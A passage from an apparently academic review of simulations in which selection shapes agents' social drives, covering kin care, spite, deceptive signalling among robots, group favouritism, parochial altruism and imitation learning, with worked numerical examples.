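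Rosseau and colleagues planned to move to Neural MMO, a virtual world where agents forage and fight. The agents would choose when to reproduce, give each child a quarter of their health and resources, and pass on their genotypes with occasional mutations. The researchers proposed rewarding agents for the survival of similar genotypes, for the births of similar agents, or for every step that similar agents stay alive. No results seem to have appeared. Even if the experiments succeed, they won't show that selection creates concern for relatives, because the designers fix the rule that turns genetic similarity into reward.

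### Moral types in a population of language models

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated selection among agents that differ in whom they care about. Each agent is a language model that plays a hunter-gatherer. It can collect plants, hunt, share health points, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent.

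A prompt assigns each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents reproduce but don't care for their young. Kin-focused agents care for their family, reciprocal agents for those who show similar moral concern, and universal agents for everyone. Children always have the same type as their parents.

Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. The table shows in how many runs at least one agent of each type was alive at the end:

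| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful. They benefited from the universal agents' help and used the surplus for their own families. They also did best when Zhou and colleagues repeated this setting with two other language models. But they died out in every run with scarce food, where others avoided less cooperative agents. They also died out in every run with less time to communicate, where they were reluctant to join hunts without a clear offer to team up. When nobody could see anyone's type, universal agents survived in all four runs, since their help didn't depend on judging others correctly.

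Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. Selfish agents survived in the fewest runs overall (4 of 20), but in the first setting they survived as often as reciprocal agents, and a population of about a dozen can lose a type by chance. The claim that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others fits the runs with hidden types, but not those with less time to communicate, in which reciprocal agents survived more often.

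In this simulation, one kin-focused agent repeatedly gave health to its offspring until the parent could no longer recover, and in a separate test such parents sometimes gave away almost everything they had. They did this because the prompt told them to care for their family. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, individual behaviour comes from following instructions, and only the success of each type is an outcome of the simulation. There is no mutation, so selection can only change how common each of the four types is. The agents also have no reward function to learn from, and the language models were already trained on human writing that describes how devoted parents behave.

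### What an experiment on parental reward would need

Some researchers try to teach AI systems to care about people directly, rather than through selection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) responds to Geoffrey Hinton's ideas about capable AI systems that care for people. It examines whether a less capable "mother" network can teach a more capable "child" network to prioritize the welfare of others, and whether this priority lasts after the mother is gone. It concludes that care has to come from outside the learner's own objective, which is a reason to study how such an objective could include care. But because the mother network supplies the care, the work provides no evidence about what selection would produce.

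An evolutionary test could combine existing parts by taking untrained newborns and inherited reward weights from Kanagawa and Doya, adding the ability to feed infants, and letting the reward depend on an infant's hunger as well as its closeness. All the weights would start near zero, so that selection could make them positive or negative, or leave them near zero.

If parents then learned to feed their young, the researchers would still have to find out what the parents valued. They could let another agent feed the infant while the parent watched. A parent rewarded for the act of feeding would gain nothing from this, and neither would one rewarded for being near its infant, as long as the infant stayed close. Only a parent rewarded for the infant's condition would receive more reward.

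## Evolution of spite, deception and in-group favouritism

Researchers have evolved agents that harm, mislead or exclude others by using kinship, local competition and rivalry between groups, which also feature in explanations of why cooperation evolves. A spiteful agent harms itself to harm another. A deceptive agent sends or withholds signals in ways that lead others to act to its benefit, whether or not it intends to mislead them. An agent that shows in-group favouritism helps only those that carry its group's mark. Nearly all of these models evolve behaviour directly, without learning, so they show which acts selection favours but not which goals a learning agent would develop.

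### Spite and negative relatedness

Under Hamilton's rule, an act spreads if r times its benefit to the recipient exceeds its cost to the actor. Harm is a negative benefit, so a costly harmful act can spread only if r is negative too. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain how this can happen. They assume a fixed number of places in the next generation, so any places that the actor and its victim lose go to bystanders. The actor's relatedness to the victim is then:

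r = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)

Q₁ is the probability that the actor shares a given gene with the victim, and Q₂ is the same probability for a bystander. So r is negative when the victim is less likely than a bystander to share the gene with the actor.

Suppose an animal gives up one surviving offspring to deprive an unrelated rival of three, and the animal's full siblings fill all four places. Q₁ is 0 and Q₂ is 0.5, so r is −1. Multiplying the harm of −3 by −1 gives 3, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the behaviour spreads. If only half of the places went to siblings, the gain would equal the cost. If the animal attacked at random, its victims would be as closely related to it as the bystanders, r would be zero, and spite could not evolve.

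Several biologists had predicted that even random harm could evolve as spite in a small population, because harming a rival raises one's relative standing. Suppose every animal has 10 young, but only as many young survive as there were parents. One animal sacrifices 1 of its young to destroy 6 of a rival's. In a population of 4, the number of young falls from 40 to 33, so the attacker can expect 4 × 9/33 = 1.09 survivors instead of 1, while the other three average 0.97. In a population of 20, the attacker can expect only 0.93. The attacker gains only if the population has fewer than seven animals.

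Patel and colleagues accept this calculation but call the attack selfish, because the attacker ends up with more surviving offspring than it otherwise would. They reserve "spite" for acts that lower the actor's lifetime fitness, which require the actor to pick out less related victims. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) would instead classify such acts by their immediate effects, which harm both actor and victim.

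In a population of N agents that meet at random, selection favours harming a partner when the partner's loss divided by N − 1 exceeds the agent's own loss. An agent whose reward includes w times its partner's payoff will therefore always make the choice that selection favours if w is −1/(N − 1). This weight is −0.33 in a population of 4 but only −0.02 in a population of 50, the size Wang and colleagues used for Cleanup and Harvest. A search with a very small population could thus produce rewards that make agents mildly hostile, just because it ranks a few agents against one another.

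### Who benefits when a rival dies

Spite also depends on how widely agents compete. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) found that models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested the importance of local competition with bacteria. One strain produces a toxin that harms a second strain. The first strain is immune to the toxin, but producing it slows its own growth.

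In their model, two randomly chosen cells start each patch of bacteria. Suppose the toxin reduces the producer's growth by 1% and a susceptible neighbour's by 10%. If producers make up 1% of the whole population and cells compete only within their patch, a producer's relative fitness is about 1.045, so the toxin spreads. If cells compete with the whole population, the producer's relative fitness is about 0.991, because growth in other patches makes up for the neighbour's losses. But spite can spread even under global competition once more than 10% of the population produces the toxin, because many cells in other patches are then producers too.

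If a single cell starts each patch, the toxin never benefits its producer, because all the neighbouring cells are immune clones. The experiments agreed with the model's main predictions that producers would do better in mixed patches than in clonal ones, and better under local competition. Spite and altruism both depend on relatedness, but as Inglis and colleagues point out, these conditions work against indiscriminate altruism.

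No experiment seems to have evolved a reward for others' losses in learning agents. The prey that came to dislike company when food was scarce had a reason to avoid one another, but not to harm one another. An agent could learn to attack a rival from an evolved reward for food alone, without hostility, if the attack soon brought it more food. To learn an attack that benefits only its siblings, it would need a further reward, which could be for the victim's loss or for the siblings' gain. We could not tell which by observing the attack.

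### Refusals that lead to fair offers

*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a model in which spite promotes fairness. The owner of a renewable resource repeatedly offers a partner either 50% or 5% of what they could extract together, and the partner demands one of the same two shares. If the owner offers 5% and the partner demands 50%, both get nothing. Patra and colleagues count this outcome as spite, and a 50% offer paired with a 50% demand as fairness.

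The resource is either full or depleted, and any deal made while it is full depletes it. A fast-growing resource then recovers regardless of what the players do, but a slow-growing one recovers only after a failed deal. Each player's strategy specifies how to respond to the other's last move in each state, which gives 16 strategies per role. Owners and partners evolved in separate populations of 10 to 100 for 100,000 generations.

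Fairness was common and spite relatively rare when the resource grew quickly. When it grew slowly and the populations were large, a cycle often emerged. Players failed to agree while the resource was depleted, which allowed it to recover, and then shared it fairly, which depleted it again.

An invented example shows how refusing deals can benefit both players. Suppose a deal yields 1 unit when the resource is full and 0.2 when it is depleted. Two players who always agree on equal shares keep a slow-growing resource depleted and get 0.1 each per round. If they fail to agree whenever it is depleted, the resource recovers, so they get nothing in one round and 0.5 each in the next, an average of 0.25. Both players gain in the long run, so their refusals are not spite under Patel and colleagues' definition. The results for fast-growing resources also show that fairness doesn't require much spite.

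*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* gives better evidence for a link. In its simulations, a selfish and a fair strategy did equally well until altruists joined the population, which gave the selfish strategy an advantage. Adding spiteful agents removed that advantage. Presumably, altruists reward selfish agents by accepting their low offers, whereas spiteful agents refuse them.

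Patra and colleagues leave learning to future work. A far-sighted learner rewarded only for its own payoff could discover that refusing a deal lets the resource recover. A short-sighted one might need a built-in dislike of low offers, or enjoyment of the other player's loss, to refuse. Human behaviour suggests that either motive is possible. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) found in two large experiments that some people who refused low offers shared fairly when they could divide money as they liked, while others were spiteful. An outer search that rewards only the refusal could find either motive.

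### Robots that mislead one another

The best-known experiments on evolved deception used simulated robots that could switch on a blue light. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed groups of ten in a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Lighting up used no energy, but it could attract competitors to the food, which had room for only eight robots.

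The population consisted of 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. Each robot's 30 genes set the connections of a small neural network that controlled its movement and light. The researchers made the members of each colony either clones or unrelated, and selected either the best 20% of individuals or all members of the best 20% of colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with robots whose lights did not work.

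| Colony members | Selection | Signals that evolved | Effect of working lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Honest | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading | Worse |

Either clonal colonies or selection between colonies was therefore enough to produce honest signals. In the 20 runs with both, robots marked the food in 12 and the poison in 8. Marking the food worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197 for marking the poison, but no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted communication.

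With neither, robots lit up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs others still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots first lit up at random. Since most gathered at the food, blue light was a useful clue to the food's location, and evolution favoured approaching the light. Robots could then exploit this attraction by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations but did not disappear.

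*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar pattern in living bacteria. In the experiment, the bacteria's chemical signaling partly broke down as relatedness fell.

### Why robots never hid the food completely

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied how robots withhold signals. They used much the same arena, with unrelated robots, and selected the best individuals. In a comparison version, robots always emitted blue light at random. As these robots gathered at the food, blue light became an increasingly reliable guide to it.

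When lighting up could evolve, the information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply, as robots lit up less, especially near the food. But the information never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment.

This happens because concealment becomes much less useful as it spreads. A robot that lights up at the food loses out only if others respond. Suppose its light attracts competitors half the time and it loses 20 points whenever they crowd it, an average loss of 10. If later generations trust the light less, and it attracts competitors only one time in ten, the average loss falls to 2. Selection against lighting up is then too weak to remove every mutation that restores it.

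This balance left robots varying widely in how often they lit up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through some runs. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light remained just as informative because more of them were at the food.

Deception probably lasted partly because these robots did not learn during their lives. A robot that learned from food rewards could stop approaching blue light after a few trips that yielded no food, so misleading signals would work mainly on inexperienced robots. But if approaching the light were itself rewarding, the robot could be misled throughout its life, as people keep enjoying artificial sweeteners. A reward for food might be enough to teach a signalling robot to keep its light off. No study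 appears to have tested either possibility by evolving the reward.

*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) builds honesty into its simulation of evolved signals. An agent at the food gains fitness for signalling to a partner that has not yet arrived and loses fitness for staying silent. A fixed rule also makes it signal in 90% of its decisions there. We can therefore infer little from its honest signals about what evolution would favour.

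### Helping by group mark

In 2006, the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published an influential model of in-group favouritism. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each has one of four visible marks and two traits that determine whether it helps neighbours with the same mark and whether it helps neighbours with different marks. An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Offspring settle next to their parents and inherit their marks and traits, apart from occasional mutations. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying per round.

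Over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, 75% of agents helped only those with their own mark, 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody, and 2% helped only those with other marks. Doubling or halving the main parameters made little difference. Because offspring live near their parents, a neighbour with the same mark is more likely to be a relative with the same habit of helping, although the marks have no value in themselves.

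*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* found that more cooperation evolves in Hammond and Axelrod's model when the groups are removed, so group marks aren't necessary for cooperation. An invented example shows how marks can reduce it. Suppose r is 0.5 for neighbours with the same mark and 0 for the rest. As in the model, the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, so helping is favoured if r is above 1/3. If 80% of neighbours have the same mark, the average r is 0.4, and an agent that can't see marks does best to help everyone. An agent that can see them does better by refusing to help the other 20%. But if only 60% of neighbours have the same mark, the average r is 0.3, so agents that can't see marks should help nobody, while those that can should still help the 60%. Whether marks increase or reduce cooperation therefore depends on who lives near whom. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*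 likewise found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to their assumptions about geography.

Agents in this model can withhold help but can't attack. If they learned under an evolved reward, the equivalent of favouritism would be a positive weight on the payoffs of agents with the same mark. They might find new ways to help their group, including some that harm outsiders. Rosseau and colleagues' reward, which values others by genetic similarity, comes closest to this, but they designed it rather than evolved it.

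### Altruism and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, studies altruism, defined as benefiting members of one's group at a cost to oneself, together with parochialism, defined as hostility towards people outside the group. Each trait lowers an individual's payoff, so it is puzzling that people often have both.

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents. Each agent is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. At the start, all are tolerant and none are altruistic. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, give the rules for meetings between groups:

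1. The meeting is peaceful with a probability equal to the share of tolerant agents in one group times their share in the other. Otherwise, it is hostile.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists.
3. The group with more parochial altruists wins with a probability of one half plus half that difference. Otherwise, the war is a draw.
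4. Each parochial altruist on either side may die in the war.

Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another are tolerant, while 30% and 10% respectively are parochial altruists. The probability that their meeting is hostile is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the probability that a hostile meeting leads to war is 0.2. The chance of war is therefore about 10%. If they go to war, the first group wins 60% of the time. Two groups with equal shares of parochial altruists never go to war, however hostile they are.

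Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor parochialism would have been viable alone under conditions that early humans probably faced, but that the two could have evolved together by promoting war. Among these models, this is the strongest support for the idea that care and hostility evolve together. But the rules partly build in the connection, because only agents with both traits count as fighters. The model shows that war could have made altruism advantageous, but it doesn't show that altruism needs war. Waibel and colleagues' robots, for example, evolved to share food among relatives without any fighting.

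As with favouritism, nobody seems to have repeated this simulation with agents that learn from inherited rewards. Such agents could learn hostile behaviour without inheriting hostile motives. For example, an agent rewarded only for its group's welfare could learn to fight if victory brought the group more food.

### Can a search produce care without hostility?

These results give only limited support to a general argument against searching for caring agents, which is that the search will also produce hostile drives. The argument assumes that care evolves only through assortment or competition between groups, and that both also favour hostility. The models support the first premise reasonably well for costly help between selfish competitors, although visible preferences can also make cooperation advantageous. They support the second much less well. Clonal groups favour altruism, but the bacteria's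 toxin had no victims in them, and the robots became honest when colonies were clonal or selection acted between colonies.

Selection can favour altruism without also favouring spite if relatives interact with each other but everyone competes for places in the next generation. If all agents also interacted at random, the assortment that supports altruism would disappear. In the model from *Spite versus Cheats* (Inglis, Brown and Buckling, 2012), spite does best with local competition and a mixture of strains nearby, while cooperation does best with global competition and many cooperators nearby. An outer loop could approximate the second situation by grouping related agents for each game but comparing their scores across a large population. Starting with hostile rewards rare or absent would also help, because the toxin could spread even under global competition once it was common enough.

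Replacing relative fitness with absolute fitness should have a similar effect. In the example with four animals, the attacker benefits only because the young compete for a fixed number of places. If every young animal survived, the attacker would have 9 offspring instead of 10 and gain nothing, while selection could still favour helping relatives. Population-based training uses relative fitness, since weaker agents copy stronger ones. A search could instead let any agent reproduce once its own score passed a fixed threshold. But if agents share a limited food supply, harming a rival still leaves more food for the attacker, so changing the scoring rule alone would not remove the incentive.

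Suppressing one harmful act can also leave others in place. Evolution kept theft rare among the self-replicating programs of Jha and colleagues, but a program that did not steal could use its greater speed to interrupt a thief and overwrite it. The number of places for programs was fixed, so each new program displaced another.

Removing group marks has the most direct evidence. It eliminates favouritism by definition, and it increased cooperation in Hammond and Axelrod's model. It may be hard with capable learners, though, because they could use almost any visible difference between agents as a mark.

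Removing hostility may also weaken some forms of cooperation. Inglis, Brown and Buckling studied bacteria that release an iron-gathering molecule that their neighbours can also use. When these cooperators competed with strains that made little of the molecule, producing the toxin was advantageous at high as well as intermediate frequencies. In the researchers' model, selection for spite is stronger where cooperation alone would succeed, and spite can make cooperation more valuable by removing competitors that exploit it. Something similar may be true of the spiteful agents that helped fairness survive. But cooperation can also be protected in other ways. In Harvest, Wang and colleagues' shared reward network produced restraint with relatively few fines.

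The models therefore don't support the claim that hostility must accompany care, but they may make the two look easier to separate than they are. Most of them give help and harm separate genes or strategies, so evolution can change one without changing the other. In an agent that learns, beliefs can connect the two. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* notes that people often see their interests as strongly opposed to someone else's, and describes how this can make harming that person seem worthwhile. An agent that cares only for its own group could likewise conclude that harming outsiders is worthwhile. It would have no hostile reward to delete, so changing its behaviour would require extending its care to outsiders.

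## Evolved drives to learn from and imitate others

Social animals learn from one another. A young bird that follows adults to a feeding place benefits from their experience without having to search. Its imitation might be innate, meaning that following or copying others is itself rewarding, as sweetness is. It might instead be instrumental, meaning that the bird has learned that copying leads to something else it finds rewarding, such as food. An outer loop could produce innate imitation by selecting a reward for copying, or instrumental imitation by selecting only other rewards and leaving each agent to learn that copying leads to them.

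As long as following adults leads to food, a bird that follows them only for food behaves the same as one that finds following itself rewarding. To tell them apart, an experimenter could move the food so that the adults no longer lead to it, give the bird time to learn this, and check whether it still follows them. If following was only a secondary reward, the bird will gradually stop. If following is itself rewarding, the bird will continue, at least when it isn't too hungry. The test works only if the bird can still learn and sometimes searches alone, since otherwise it couldn't discover that following no longer leads to food.

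### When copying pays

In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that the ability to copy others may not benefit a population, even though copying saves effort. This result became known as Rogers' paradox.

An invented example shows why. The right behaviour is worth 10 and any other is worth 0. In each generation, there is a 20% chance that the environment changes and makes all existing behaviour wrong. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but use up 4 in doing so, which leaves them with 6. Copiers use up nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. If p is the proportion of copiers and q is the average chance that a copier is right, then:

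q = 0.8 × [(1 − p) + pq]

The 0.8 is the chance that the environment has stayed the same, and the part in brackets is the chance that the copied individual was right.

| Copiers in the population | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 8.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 74% | 7.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 62.5% | 60% | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
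| 90% | 29% | 2.9 | 6 | 3.2 |

Copiers do better than individual learners, and so spread, until they make up 62.5% of the population. Everyone's payoff is then 6, the same as before there were any copiers. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, similarly warn that imitation can drive out innovation that takes effort, and that imitation then becomes less valuable.

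The paradox depends on copying blindly. Suppose everyone copies first, can tell whether the result works, and learns individually if it doesn't. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behaviour, so a copied behaviour works 80% of the time and the average payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that in newer models, copying benefits whole populations under a range of conditions. An outer loop is therefore unlikely to favour a strong reward for copying regardless of the result, except while few agents have it.

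In 2010, Rendell and colleagues tested copying in a computer tournament. Entrants submitted strategies for agents that could, on each turn, try out a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour they already knew. Agents earned points only by using a known behaviour, and the value of each behaviour could change. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did very well, even when copying took no less effort than learning alone. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) report in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* that the best strategies copied on over 90% of turns. This presumably means turns spent learning, since an agent that hardly ever used what it knew would have earned very little.

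Copying won because agents tended to use the most rewarding behaviour they knew, which filtered the information available to copiers. Unlike the copiers in the example, these copiers could also drop a behaviour that was no longer rewarding, and the winning strategy gave less weight to older information. But people wrote the strategies, so the tournament showed which rules for copying worked well without testing whether selection would make copying rewarding.

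### Copying built into the learner

In *Social learning and cultural evolution in embodied and situated agents*, Acerbi and Nolfi (2007) built in imitation as an objective. Their simulated robots had to approach two kinds of edible object and avoid two poisonous kinds. The robots learned by trying random changes to their neural networks and mostly keeping those that improved their score. After 100,000 rounds, only 2 of 10 robots had learned to categorise the objects well.

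The researchers then used the best robot as a model for beginners. A beginner received the same sensory input as the expert and learned by reducing the difference between its own outputs and the expert's. Some beginners imitated for 50,000 rounds, then spent another 50,000 gradually shifting towards improving their own foraging. They did better than robots that only imitated and robots that learned alone. Imitation alone did worse because tiny errors in movement add up, so a robot that closely matches the expert's outputs can still miss the food.

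The difference grew when the best robot of each generation became the model for the next. Performance deteriorated with imitation alone but improved with both kinds of learning. In the latter case, the best robot of the second generation reached one type of poisonous object about 10% of the time, while the best of the tenth never did. This supports the theory's point that copying works best when learners can correct what they copy. The experiment doesn't show whether a drive to imitate would evolve, because the researchers supplied it.

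In a later experiment, a social bias did evolve. Acerbi and Marocco (2009), in *Orienting Learning By Exploiting Sociality*, placed ten simulated robots in an arena with a white area and a black area. Each robot started with 2,000 units of energy. It lost one unit per step outside the two areas, none in the white area, and 0 to 5 in the black area, depending on the condition. At 5 units per step, a robot that stayed in the black area would die within 400 steps.

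The robots could not sense their energy. When a robot happened to enter an area, it learned to stay there longer, whichever area it was. One gene set how strongly it learned, and another determined whether the presence of other robots affected that strength. Robots with the social version of the second gene learned ten times as strongly when all ten robots were in the area as when they were there alone. Whenever a robot died, a newborn inherited both genes, with occasional mutations, from a robot that had lived at least 2,000 steps.

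Acerbi and Marocco ran 100 populations in each of 11 conditions. The social gene had no advantage when the black area was no worse than the space outside, but it usually spread when the black area was more dangerous. At losses of 3 or more units per step, at least eight of the ten robots had the gene in roughly 50–60% of populations. Relying on others became more useful as it spread, unlike in Rogers' model. The white area stayed safe throughout, so information never went out of date. Robots that settled in the black area also died sooner, so the surviving robots were better guides.

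This bias is innate, since a robot that can't sense its energy can't learn whether joining others has led it to the right place. It would presumably keep settling where others gathered, even in the black area. But the outer loop changed how fast the robots learned in company, and they did not seek company for its own sake.

### A search for copying rules

An outer loop can also select a rule for when and whom to copy. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) gave 100 agents a puzzle whose solutions were strings of 15 ones and zeros. Changing one digit could change how much several others contributed to the payoff, so an agent that made only small improvements easily got stuck. At each of 200 steps, each agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others and produced a new solution. All 100 agents used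 the same neural network, trained by reinforcement learning over 5,700 rounds, each with a new puzzle.

The network passed through several rules that researchers already knew from studies of people and animals:

1. It began by producing random solutions and ignoring the others.
2. After about 1,500 rounds, it copied the most common solution.
3. After about 2,500 rounds, it copied the best solution.
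4. After 3,000 rounds, it began to copy the best solution only if that was better than the agent's own, and otherwise to search at random.

The final rule earned 83.03 on average, compared with 77.54 for the best of 12 hand-designed rules; the best possible solution earns 100. Some of these discoveries were easier because the inputs included how common each solution was and how the payoffs ranked. Learning took longer without either.

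Ha and Jeong describe the last step as long-term cooperation, because the others have something worth copying only if someone searches for new solutions. But every agent used the same rule, so that rule never competed with one that left the searching to others. Economists' models predict that such free-riding will reduce exploration below the level that is best for the group. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports mixed evidence for this in people.

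The agents had no drive to copy, since their reward was only the payoff of their own solutions. Human copying rules may also arise without such a drive. Researchers have documented at least 26 of these rules, and usually assume that each is specialised and doesn't depend on experience. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues instead that ordinary reward learning can explain key parts of them. People would then copy the successful because doing so has been rewarded in the past. The best rule also depends on the learner. In the model from *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, limits on what agents can represent shift the balance between copying strategies.

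### Learning to copy from reward alone

Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to discover imitation, even when copying would help an agent that is rewarded only for its own success. Such an agent should learn to copy if imitation is instrumental. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents do so in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid world with three identical goals that agents had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. A correct visit earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.5. Beginners shared the world with experts, who turned from red to blue as they earned points.

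In every run, beginner agents using a standard learning algorithm visited one goal, collected their point and stopped. Ndousse and colleagues explain the problem with the example of an agent that watches an expert unlock a door. The algorithm changes the agent's policy in proportion to the reward the agent earns. If the agent earns no reward in that episode, the update is zero and the agent learns nothing from watching the expert.

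The researchers therefore gave beginners the extra task of predicting what they would see next. This added no reward, but it forced the network to represent what the experts did. Most of these beginners eventually outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert lost reward finding the right order, and then followed it. They also followed new experts through a maze they had never seen.

Ndousse and colleagues also ran the experiment without the penalty for wrong visits. The agents then learned to find the order themselves and did not come to rely on experts, as we would expect if copying is instrumental. But agents that always trained with experts became so dependent on them that they stopped exploring when alone. Mixing solo episodes into the training prevented this, and the resulting agent did better alone than agents that had never trained with an expert.

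The prediction task didn't help in a richer world. Ye and colleagues tried it in a multi-agent version of Craftax, a game like Minecraft with 22 achievements. Agents averaged 15.44 achievements whether or not they could see an expert. This is weak evidence against social learning, because the experts averaged only 15.84 and there was almost nothing to gain by copying them. Agents did benefit from what others built. When they used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time.

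### Imitation within a single episode

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to copy a route after seeing it once. They moved the task of visiting goals in a hidden order into a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. A scripted expert appeared and disappeared during training, so agents had to remember what it had shown them. The researchers also trained the agents to predict the expert's position, using what they call an attention loss. This loss gave no reward, but it made the network keep track of the expert.

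They measured copying with a score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score, and the three values of A are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20 and an agent scores 0 alone. If the agent follows perfectly but remembers nothing, it scores 20 with the expert present throughout and 10 with the expert present for the first half, so its CT is 0.75. If it also remembers the route perfectly, its CT is 1. An agent that doesn't use the expert has a CT of about 0.

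In a small, flat world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, approached 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell back towards 0 while its score continued to rise. The agent could still learn, but it stopped relying on the expert once it had a better method, which was to work out the order by experiment. This is good evidence that its copying was instrumental. The researchers had to keep making the worlds harder to keep agents copying.

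The trained agent behaved differently once the researchers stopped adjusting its network. Every order of goals works equally well in reverse, but in 1,000 trials the agent always went in the direction the expert had shown. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied it and kept following it after the expert had left, although wrong goals lost it points. It had met only near-perfect experts in training. If training is the outer loop and an episode is a lifetime, the agent began each lifetime with a policy of copying, which its own experience didn't correct. It would pass a test for innate imitation even though it was never given a reward for imitating.

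*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the same project, explains when instrumental copying can't develop. If an agent sees everything that affects its reward, learns about each situation separately, and has a reward that doesn't depend on the expert's actions, it gains nothing from watching the expert. Copying is useful only if something is hidden from the learner or too complicated for it to work out. Copying therefore makes up for a learner's limits, much as added rewards do.

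The experiments differ in what the outer loop was free to change:

| Experiment | Changed by the outer loop | Supplied by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Acerbi and Nolfi | Which robot served as the model | The objective of imitating |
| Acerbi and Marocco | Strength of learning, alone or in company | A tendency to settle in any area |
| Ha and Jeong | A copying rule | Others' payoffs, ranks and frequencies |
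| Ndousse and colleagues | A whole policy | The task of predicting the next view |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | A whole policy | An attention bias towards the expert |

None of these outer loops could select an attention bias or a reward for copying. Kanagawa and Doya's prey evolved an attraction to company, which might lead to copying by keeping animals close enough to learn from one another, but it doesn't reward copying.

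### Does curiosity need a social direction?

The attention bias matters for a disagreement about what a general learner needs at birth. Byrnes suggests that the simplest reward function for a powerful AGI would combine curiosity with a drive to pay attention to people and their speech. With curiosity alone, an agent might study the colours of pebbles forever, or run a simple program in its head that keeps producing complicated patterns. He thinks that brainstem circuits that respond to faces, and probably to speech, direct a child's curiosity towards people.

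Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that general curiosity is enough if it includes empowerment, the drive to increase one's influence over what happens next. Infants hear speech all the time, so any good learner will build a model of it, and will then learn to speak by trying to affect what it hears. People are also hard to influence and worth influencing, which gives a child reason enough to study them. Cannell accepts that inborn detectors for faces or speech may speed this up, but not that they are necessary. (The two also disagree about how many other social drives are innate.)

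Bhoopchand and colleagues provide the best evidence for Byrnes's side. Without the attention loss, their agents treated the expert as background noise and scored zero. The researchers compare this loss to the bias towards other people that infants show from a very young age. The results of Ndousse and colleagues support Cannell's side, because their agents learned from experts using a prediction task that made no reference to other agents. But their world was a small grid in which little moved except the agents, so almost any attempt to predict it would have drawn attention to the experts.

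Neither experiment tested curiosity, because the extra tasks shaped what the network represented but didn't reward the agent for seeking anything out. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make a point closer to Byrnes's when they note that designers who use curiosity methods must still decide the direction of exploration. Unlike Byrnes, they expect competition and cooperation between agents to supply that direction, without an inborn interest in others.

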